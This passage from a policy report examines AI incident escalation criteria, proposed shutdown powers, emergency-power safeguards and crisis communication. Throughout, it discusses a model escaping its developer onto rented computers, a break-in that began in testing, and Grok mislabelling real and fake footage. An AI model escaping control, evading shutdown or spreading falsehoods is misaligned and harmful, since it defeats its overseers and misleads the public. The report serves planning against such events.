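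### Eight criteria for AI incidents

The most detailed test of possible triggers for AI is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). To determine which incidents call for an international response, an assessor works through its eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
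| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
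| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

The three outcomes are "escalate", meaning countries need to coordinate; "alert", meaning they should share information or offer help; and "discard", meaning no international response is needed. The third criterion is the most useful in an emergency because it can be met before anyone gets hurt. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. The runaway model would meet this criterion as soon as its developer lost control of it. The bypass of Fable's safeguards probably would not, and since nobody reported severe harm from it, it might have merited an alert at most.

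Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code was an easy case for escalation. A harder case involved users of the chatbot Grok making sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would fall below the threshold, but the fourth criterion allows assessors to judge the images together.

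The paper is not quite consistent about the Grok case. It reports that the case passed the severity test once the images were grouped, but also that it scored only 3 in each separate category of harm. A stricter assessor could have reached a different result. In another case, OpenAI allegedly failed to tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI did not cause the attack, although police would have wanted the warning.

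Existing rules have worse triggers, according to Gomez and colleagues. Most of those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer can usually detect the theft but not the later harm, and the people who see the harm may not know about the theft. The rules also tend to apply to each incident separately, and they use terms such as "serious harm to a person's health" that a developer has no way to measure. EU rules for computer failures at financial firms are more practical, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

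Some harms have no starting point that could serve as a trigger. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm set to a fixed level would go off either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead, as banks do with fraud losses. That is sensible, but a slow rise in distress is more a matter for regulators and doctors than for an emergency commander.

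Ten cases are enough to find holes in the criteria but too few to estimate how often they would raise false alarms. The people who wrote the criteria also judged the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a trigger that depends even less on harm. A developer would write down why its model doesn't threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to notify the government, which could then coordinate containment. The September escape at OpenAI disproved an assumption in the company's safety case, so it would have counted at once if that safety case had been part of such an argument. But a developer could avoid the trigger by making vague claims.

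### Powers written for AI

A trigger is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the main powers the think tank proposed. Ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises.

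The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that ministers relying on laws from 20 or 50 years ago might pull levers that are attached to nothing. The American order suggests a different risk, that an old law may still work but have the wrong effect.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted a narrower power as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let ministers shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise a computer network and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving a shutdown order and would have to practise carrying it out.

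In September 2026, the UK government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That argument is good for a model on American servers but weak for a dangerous system in a British data centre. It also doesn't apply to the power to demand information.

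American politicians have also made proposals. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a state power in November, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* that Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill under which a judge would decide.

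| | Who gives the order | What has to happen first | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce decides that access is an export needing a licence | A company sued on 23 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An appeals court can review the order afterwards |
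| Sobel's amendment | UK secretary of state | A compromised network, a contribution from AI and a catastrophic risk | The High Court can cancel enforcement measures and award compensation |
| California's proposal | State authorities | Grave danger that the company cannot or will not contain | The company can appeal, but the order stays in force |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A risk of over 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The judge decides beforehand |

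Several of these would not cover the runaway model. It pays to rent its computers, so it may not have compromised any network as Sobel's amendment uses the term. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and this model is unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act also excludes incidents in structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began in such testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in. Anthropic's draft mainly concerns whether a company may release a model, so it doesn't help once a model has escaped.

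California's proposal fits the case best because it would require AI companies to plan containment with cloud providers and let independent experts test the plan. But Newsom's report acknowledges that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable, and California can't command a provider in another country. International arrangements would have to cover foreign providers, and Chatham House points out that institutions can activate protocols agreed in advance without waiting for states to reach consensus.

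### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government can abuse standing emergency powers. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined national constitutions, about nine in ten of which contain emergency provisions. They found that the more advantages those provisions gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. This surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

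The study can't prove that emergency powers cost lives. Countries where leaders give themselves strong powers may also have worse hospitals and less honest officials, and these differences are hard to adjust for fully. Constitutional powers that suspend people's rights are also far broader than an order to switch off one AI model. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that more power means a better response.

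The June order shows how suspicion can arise even without proof of abuse. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the dispute over that label was already in court when the order came. The defence secretary celebrated the order publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government may have been sincerely worried about security, but outsiders couldn't tell because it had published no standard.

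People who favour emergency powers propose four safeguards. The simplest is a narrow scope, so that a minister can switch off a dangerous system but can't, for example, punish a company for its politics. But a dangerous case may fall just outside a narrow definition, as the example of the runaway model shows.

An expiry date limits an emergency power only if someone other than its holder must approve an extension. US law lets a president renew a national emergency alone, and every president since Carter has renewed the one he declared over Iran in 1979. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them. Neither Lieu's bill nor Sobel's amendment sets an end date for a shutdown order.

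Judges can check an order before or after it takes effect. Under Anthropic's draft, they check it beforehand, which protects companies best but could take too long if harm is doubling every few hours. Under Lieu's bill, the order takes effect at once, and the company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. Reviewing the order afterward suits an emergency, though a company might lose most of its customers before a judge heard the case. Compensation for mistaken orders, which Sobel's amendment allows for enforcement measures, would make the wait for a hearing easier to accept.

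Publication takes little effort and does a good deal to discourage abuse. Sobel's amendment would require ministers to explain an order to Parliament within seven days, so they could still act first. The public learned the contents of the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. The administration has since reportedly finalised a "voluntary" framework for advanced models without making it public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework works as compulsory licensing.

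The objection about abuse is weaker than it first appears, because without a new power, officials can stretch old ones that have none of these safeguards. But a new law with good safeguards doesn't remove the old powers, so an impatient government could still use export controls. Anthropic's draft deals with this by allowing only the Commerce Department to seek a halt to a model's release. Few of the other proposals seem to address the problem.

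## What the public should be told, and who should tell it

Whoever orders a shutdown also has to explain it. If stopping a runaway model also takes down a clinic's booking system, patients will want to know whether anyone has seen their records and when the system will be back. Officials may not know the answer to either question. A communication plan can settle who speaks, where people can check that a message is genuine, and what the speaker may say before officials have those answers.

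### What a plan settles in advance

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes widely used guidance for health emergencies. The first six rows of this table draw on the chapter on communication plans in the CDC's *CERC* (2014). The last row is advice American regulators gave after a false missile alert in Hawaii.

| Settled in advance | Advice | For the runaway model, for example |
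|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | Choose people for ability and availability, not rank, and train backups | A cyber official, with an independent AI expert to confirm the facts |
| Channels | List the websites, accounts and newsroom contacts, including night numbers | A government page that doesn't run on the affected provider's machines |
| Draft messages | Write and clear as much as possible, leaving blanks | "Some services are down because we have disconnected machines at …" |
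| Clearance | Three people check each message, at the same time if possible | A deputy for each of them at night |
| Release authority | Agree in writing who releases what | The company confirms the escape, and the government tells people what to do |
| Uncertainty | State what is unknown and how you are finding out | "We don't know yet whether it copied any records. Next update at 6 pm." |
| Errors | Correct a mistake on every system that carried it | A correction ready to send, and two people who can send it |

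The communications director, a policy director and an expert on the subject clear a message. CDC would leave lawyers out unless the message raises a specific legal issue. A message about an AI company's escaped model would nearly always raise one, so the company and the government should agree beforehand how long the company's lawyers may take to review it.

CDC's updated introduction to *CERC* (2018) gives six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first two can conflict. CDC says a message can be right without being complete, as long as it identifies what is still unknown. Being first matters because people often continue to prefer the source they heard first.

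The CDC calls this guidance evidence-based and says it rests on psychology, communication research and lessons from past emergencies. The introduction's support is rather indirect. For example, it cites a paper on recovery from trauma for the claim that giving people something to do calms them. That paper is reasonable support, but it doesn't compare emergencies where officials followed the principles with ones where they didn't.

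Van der Bles and colleagues tested the advice on uncertainty more directly in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that the figure might be wrong reduced trust more. The figures concerned subjects such as unemployment, so frightened people might react differently, but the result suggests that it is better to announce "between 200 and 500 clinics" than "an uncertain number".

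### The fear of panic

Officials sometimes hold back bad news because they expect people to panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, spent decades looking for such panic and concluded that it was very rare. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he found that people flee without regard for others mainly when they think they are about to be trapped, feel powerless and believe nobody will help them. Much more often, people in danger look for their relatives, help strangers and ask others what is going on. Survivors of the World Trade Center attacks described a mostly orderly evacuation, and many had stopped first to collect belongings or make calls.

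Too little fear may therefore be the more common problem. A message that plays down the danger gives people another reason to delay.

Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that people in authority can fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. During Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to switch from search and rescue to stopping looters while people were still waiting on roofs. He gave the order amid reports of violence that later proved greatly exaggerated.

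"Elite panic" is an interpretation of cases like this one, and nobody has measured how often it happens. Quarantelli's finding also depends on a fairly narrow definition of panic. A bank run doesn't meet it, because each customer who withdraws money may be acting sensibly, but the run can still destroy the bank. So the research is a good reason to warn people about dangers they can act on, but a weaker reason to think announcements are never harmful.

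### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency held an unannounced missile drill as one shift handed over to the next. The night supervisor had mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes earlier, and the day supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift, so nobody was supervising the day staff. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but also the wording of a live alert. One officer believed the attack was real and sent the public this message: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

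McGinnis gave this account to a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks. Details of the delay that followed come from the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018), its final *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* and news reports.

| Time | What happened |
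|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert reaches phones, television and radio |
| 8:09 | The governor learns that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops repeats but sends nothing to phones that already have it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:22 | It has reached all the major broadcast stations |
| 8:24 | The governor passes the correction on |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones through the alert system |

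MPR News (2018) reported that the governor blamed part of the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's few staff, and saturated mobile networks made it hard for officials to reach each other, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

The military had quickly confirmed that there was no missile, so staff spent hardly any of the 38 minutes finding out the truth. They had no procedure for an all-clear and no message ready, so they had to work out which kind of alert they could use for a correction, check with FEMA and then write it. Requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer thought the threat was real. At the time, FCC rules didn't require states' alert plans to cover preventing or correcting false alerts.

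A CDC study of Twitter posts by Murthy and colleagues (2019) found that during the 38 minutes people expressed fear, but also passed on information and tried to find out whether the alert was genuine. Afterwards many criticised the authorities or complained that they hadn't known what to do. People who post during a missile alert aren't typical of everyone, but their posts look more like a search for instructions than the "widespread panic" McGinnis described to the senators. The alert told people to take shelter without explaining what would count as shelter or who was giving the instruction.

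The worry that false alerts weaken later ones has better support. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This finding may not apply to Hawaii, which had a single memorable false alarm rather than many.

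### AI-made falsehoods after two attacks

*Adding Fuel to the Fire* (Stockwell, Janjeva and McDonald, 2026), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, examines how AI spreads falsehoods after attacks and other emergencies. The team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). They identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI contributed to false information. They counted only crises where AI played this role, so the total can't be used to judge how common the problem is.

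The first was the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. The suspect was a 17-year-old born in Wales, but a website called Channel3Now published a false name, and a rumour spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that the site's owners had set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. Others posted AI-generated songs that urged listeners to hunt people down. Days of riots followed, with attacks on migrant communities. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) recounts that a parliamentary inquiry found that the lack of official facts about the suspect had left room for the rumours.

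In May 2025, the same police force again had to decide what to tell the public after a man drove a car into a crowd at Liverpool's football parade. Within about two hours, police announced that they had arrested a white British man. False claims about an immigrant still circulated, 40% of them from inauthentic accounts, but no riots followed. The crimes and suspects were different, so the comparison can't prove that the announcement prevented violence, but it does make early disclosure of basic facts look sensible.

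In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A deepfake, a realistic AI-made fake, showed one of the survivors appearing to fake his injuries, and people viewed it more than 10 million times. Grok, which is built into the social network X, wrongly identified a deepfake of the attack as genuine. It also misidentified a picture of Ahmed al Ahmed, the bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen, as a hostage held by Hamas, and real footage of the attack as a cyclone. Grok's developer answered reporters' questions with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025).

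Chatbots can also make people doubt true information. Grok labelled a genuine video from London's Metropolitan Police as fake, and that claim got two million views. A government could therefore publish an accurate warning that some people disbelieve because a chatbot labelled it false.

None of these figures measures how much AI changed what people did. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, cites an analysis of the Southport riots in which people were three times more likely to view violent xenophobic material if it was AI-generated. But people who viewed the material may not have believed it, and those who rioted might have done so after reading an ordinary false rumour. CREST, a British security research centre, notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the effects of foreign states' disinformation. In the 2024 European elections, AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the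 disinformation that fact-checkers detected, according to DI's *AI kontra dezinformacja*, a Polish report on the institute's work.

The Turing team wants the British government to write a plan for responding to AI falsehoods, with indicators to monitor, severity thresholds for escalation, and agreed ways to exchange data with AI companies. Chatbots would display a warning when users ask about an event that is still unfolding. The team also wants the Frontier Model Forum to set up channels for sharing threat intelligence, and the media regulator Ofcom to look at the advertising money behind sites like Channel3Now.

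The chatbot warning is the easiest of these to defend, because it would be true in every crisis and AI companies could add it now. The thresholds will be harder to write. A joke could trigger a threshold based on views, and a threshold that requires evidence of harm may be met too late.

In September 2026 the British government announced a National Centre for Information Defence, which will bring together intelligence agencies, police and social media companies. Biometric Update's *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows* describes the centre's job as stopping attacks by hostile states. That job would not easily cover a site whose owners seem mainly to have wanted advertising revenue.

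### A rumour about a bank

The think tank Demos and the Turing Institute brought together 30 experts in September 2025 to work out how unreliable information could start or worsen a crisis. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) reports the results. "Epistemic security" here means a society's ability to produce and share trustworthy information. The experts developed four scenarios: a run on the banks, a chemical attack blamed on a minority through deepfakes, a legal system full of corrupted records, and a foreign power that uses its control of digital services as a weapon.

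In the bank scenario, a hostile state first spreads exaggerated stories about British banks over a long period. Thieves then take small amounts from real accounts, and the state presents these thefts as proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures tell people to withdraw their money. So many customers try at once that banking apps fail, which looks like further proof. Finally, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and people take this as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

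In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. Seger (2026) explains in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that the rumours seemed credible because the bank's share price really had fallen.

By the end of this scenario, an official who only announces that the banks are safe would struggle to reassure customers, who can see that their apps don't work. The official would do better to explain why the apps are failing, repeat what deposit insurance covers and tell people when they can expect their money. The insurance has to exist already, because an announcement can direct people to it but can't replace it.

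The experts identified seven areas for action across the four scenarios, including local news, media literacy, digital signatures that show where content came from, and crisis procedures for online platforms. These are sensible places to look, but each scenario is a chain of plausible steps, with no estimate of how likely the whole chain is. Experts who have just mapped a problem are also likely to find that it needs work in many areas. Seger acknowledges that each of the seven is a massive undertaking. For an emergency next month, the procedures for platforms are probably the most useful.

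### When an AI system is the emergency

During a flood, emergency services can usually see the water, and people gain little by impersonating a spokesperson. An AI crisis could be harder to explain for four reasons.

Officials are easy to imitate. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed Catherine Connolly, the candidate who went on to win, withdrawing from the race and calling off the vote. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. That may be fast enough a week before a vote, but it would be much too slow for a fake evacuation order. A government can reduce the danger by choosing one official page in advance, listing every genuine statement there and teaching broadcasters to check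 it. Digital signatures would help newsrooms more than they would help a family deciding whether to leave home.

The company may also be the only organisation that knows what happened, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Sometimes even the company doesn't know, as with Anthropic's false police tip. Once it does, it shouldn't decide alone what to publish. Governments have a trust problem too, since only 43% of Britons consider theirs trustworthy, according to Seger. It seems best for the company to supply the technical facts, an emergency agency to tell people what to do, and outside experts who have seen the evidence to confirm or dispute the account.

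The cause of a crisis may stay unknown for days, as RAND's players found when they couldn't tell a Chinese attack from a rogue AI. A spokesperson who guesses wrong could start a second, diplomatic crisis. But people usually don't need to know the cause to protect themselves. A water company can tell customers to boil their water before anyone knows who changed the chemical controls.

Finally, a public explanation can help attackers. If officials describe an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, criminals can look for other hospitals that have it, and an escaped AI agent with internet access can read the same statement. Security teams already tell affected organisations first and publish the details after a repair. In a crisis, officials could tell the public which services are unsafe and what to do, and give hospitals the technical details privately. But a company can also use the risk of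 helping attackers as an excuse to hide an embarrassing mistake, so somebody outside the company should review what it withholds and set a date for publishing it.

### Warnings before, labels during, corrections after

A spokesperson can warn people about falsehoods before they spread or correct them afterwards. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, and told some of them which were which before, during or just after reading. A week later, people told just after reading misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than people who were never told. The reduction was 8.6% for people told during reading and 5.7% for people told before. This is some evidence against putting all the effort into advance warnings.

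Advance warnings can instead teach people to recognise a trick that many falsehoods share, an approach researchers call inoculation. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. When asked within a day, viewers recognised the techniques about 5% more often on average. The effect is small, but a video can reach millions of people cheaply.

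Warnings about fakes may teach people to distrust everything. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more willing to call any headline false, including the true ones. In a crisis, that kind of distrust could lead people to ignore a real evacuation order. Specific advice, such as "we will never phone to ask you to move your savings", probably carries less of that risk than a general warning about deepfakes.

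Labels on individual posts have larger effects. Martel and Rand (2024) found in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with the least trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

AI can help with corrections too. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes a study in which 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that gave them tailored counter-evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The Turing team sees a possible use for such chatbots in emergencies. But an hour after an attack there may be no evidence to give a chatbot, as Grok's performance suggests, whereas people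 have already collected the evidence against an old theory about the moon landings.

All these experiments measured beliefs or intentions, mostly in calm conditions. They don't show how many people would leave a dangerous building. Labels and corrections also require somebody to know the truth. They would have helped in Hawaii, where the agency knew it almost at once, but they wouldn't help in the first days of an attack by an unidentified AI system.

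### The case against scripts

The Hawaii alert was itself a script, written in calm conditions. It expressed complete certainty, and an officer could send it without adding any facts. Critics can reasonably ask whether preparing more messages would produce more such mistakes. A draft that begins "the situation is under control" is tempting to use because it is already approved, and officials tend to defend what they have said on television.

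Officials can make the same mistake without a script. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general wrote on Twitter that masks were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, and urged people to stop buying them. On 3 April CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings. Officials had feared that hospitals would run out of masks. They could have given that as the reason, and it would have stayed true when the scientific advice changed. CDC's guidance already warned against overstating what is known, which suggests that written principles achieve little if senior officials don't follow them.

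A plan doesn't have to contain finished statements, which answers the critics' objection. CDC describes a plan as a general structure rather than a step-by-step document. Drafts can leave the cause, the scale and the time of the next update blank, so that nobody can send them without checking. Institutions can safely finish some sentences in advance because they will be true whatever caused the crisis, such as those explaining how to reach the official page or what to do if a hospital's phones fail. Claims about blame or safety should wait for evidence.

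Prepared text with blanks to fill in works for most messages, but less well for an alert that has to go out in seconds. A second person should have to approve such an alert, and a correction should be just as ready to send. Staff should practise sending both in the same drill, on a system that can't reach the public.

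## Why institutions put off preparing, and whether a crisis is needed first

Drafting an alert costs very little, but a standing response team costs money every year, whether or not a crisis comes. With the team's fit to the crisis added to the earlier cost test, a government should pay for such a team if

*p* × *f* × *R* > *C*

where *p* and *C* are again the yearly chance of a crisis and the yearly cost, now including upkeep and false alarms. The new term *f* is the chance that the team's capacity fits the crisis, and *R* is the loss a fitting team would avoid compared with improvising.

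Suppose a government is considering a team to deal with AI agents that escape onto rented computers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year, staff and equipment cost $20 million, exercises $4 million and false alarms $6 million, so the total annual cost, *C*, is $30 million. The chance of a serious AI crisis is 2% a year, and a team suited to that crisis would save $5 billion.

| Chance that the team fits (*f*) | Average benefit a year | Benefit minus cost |
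|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $20 million |
| 30% | $30 million | 0 |
| 10% | $10 million | −$20 million |

Doubling *f*, the share of crises a team fits, has the same effect as doubling the chance of a crisis, and planners have much more influence over *f*. A general team that fits 80% of crises but saves only $2 billion is worth $32 million a year, slightly more than it costs. A specialised team that saves $6 billion but fits only 20% of crises is worth $24 million a year, so the government should not pay for it.

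*R* can also be smaller than it looks, because people may avoid much of the loss by improvising. An institution that declines to prepare is therefore not always making a mistake. But the rule adds up costs and benefits for everyone, while the officials who decide may bear the costs without getting credit for the benefits.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) tested whether American voters give presidents a reason to prepare for disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness included programmes such as flood control and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year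 on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and how the president's party had previously done there. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Relief seems to have won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for things like clearing debris.

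They also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million, while the extra spending came to about $6.7 million. That is a return of about $7.37 per dollar in one cycle, or about $15 over the life of the investment after allowing for interest and depreciation.

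People often quote the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The standard error implies that the return in one cycle could range from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 figure is also an average, and the next project a government funds may be worth less than the ones it chose first.

The more important limit for AI is that Healy and Malhotra found no significant additional effect on damage when they looked separately at spending meant to improve the response, such as training and contingency planning. Their estimate was imprecise, and it covered only damage to property and crops, so it would miss any lives that a better response saved. Still, the $15 figure is evidence for flood defences and similar projects, and it doesn't show that an AI response team would pay for itself.

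Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention, which they define to include preparedness. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. They also asked people to judge imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

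Both studies could be right, because people in the survey learned what the governor had done, while real voters may never hear about a new flood wall. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. But the governors in the survey were hypothetical and had no opponents to attack the tax rise, and 11 referendums is a small sample, especially as politicians may have held some of them just after a disaster. If lack of information is the main problem, publishing the results of AI exercises could help politicians as well as responders.

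### The disaster that did not happen

Even well-informed voters can't see the damage that preparation prevented. In the late 1990s, the US government's Project Impact gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage. Thomas Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, notes that the programme was easier to cancel because there was little evaluation data to prove it worked.

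Successful AI preparations would have the same problem. If a cloud provider closed a runaway model's account within ten minutes, nobody would know whether the model would otherwise have spread to four countries or stopped by itself. A government could partly solve this by agreeing beforehand to judge the preparations on how they perform in unannounced drills.

Interest also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra treat this as a sharp decline, though the difference between the two questions exaggerates it. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008,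 so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

Capacity also decays, even if funding continues. If a fifth of the people on an emergency contact list change jobs each year and nobody updates it, only about a third of the entries are still right after five years (0.8^5). The government may still believe that *f* is the same as when it wrote the list. Regular use would keep the list accurate, but the cost of that use has to be included in *C*. AI companies also have a reason to underinvest, because much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public.

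### Windows for reform

Many people conclude that serious preparation has to wait for a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in September, according to the Associated Press article *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policy as three streams that usually run separately. Problems compete for officials' attention, experts and campaigners develop solutions, and politics changes with elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens and reform becomes possible. The window may close within months, so a workable solution usually has to exist before it opens.

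A disaster can open such a window by becoming what Kingdon called a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Birkland's stricter definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and must cause harm or reveal possible future harm. The harm must fall mainly on a particular area or community, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will change anything.

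The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but often don't lead to new policy, partly because each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event is often not enough, and that opportunities for policy change tend to arise as experience accumulates.

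People can also learn from a disaster elsewhere. In January 2005, experts warned that the flood defences in California's Central Valley were dangerously weak. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved a measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, including many who lived far from most of the planned work.

Living through a disaster may persuade individuals less than this theory suggests. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people affected by disasters were not systematically more willing to pay for preparedness. Information about a measure's cost and effectiveness did change people's support. So a crisis may create an opportunity for reform mainly by changing what politicians pay attention to, and campaigners could inform the public without one.

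### Agreements drafted in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 report from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that competition between the United States and China, weak institutions and the power of private companies have made cooperation on AI nearly impossible, and that durable international governance may emerge only after a crisis. It draws lessons from three earlier crises.

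| Crisis | What changed afterwards | Chatham House's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Stricter bank capital rules, more supervision and a larger role for the G20 | All major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had authority |
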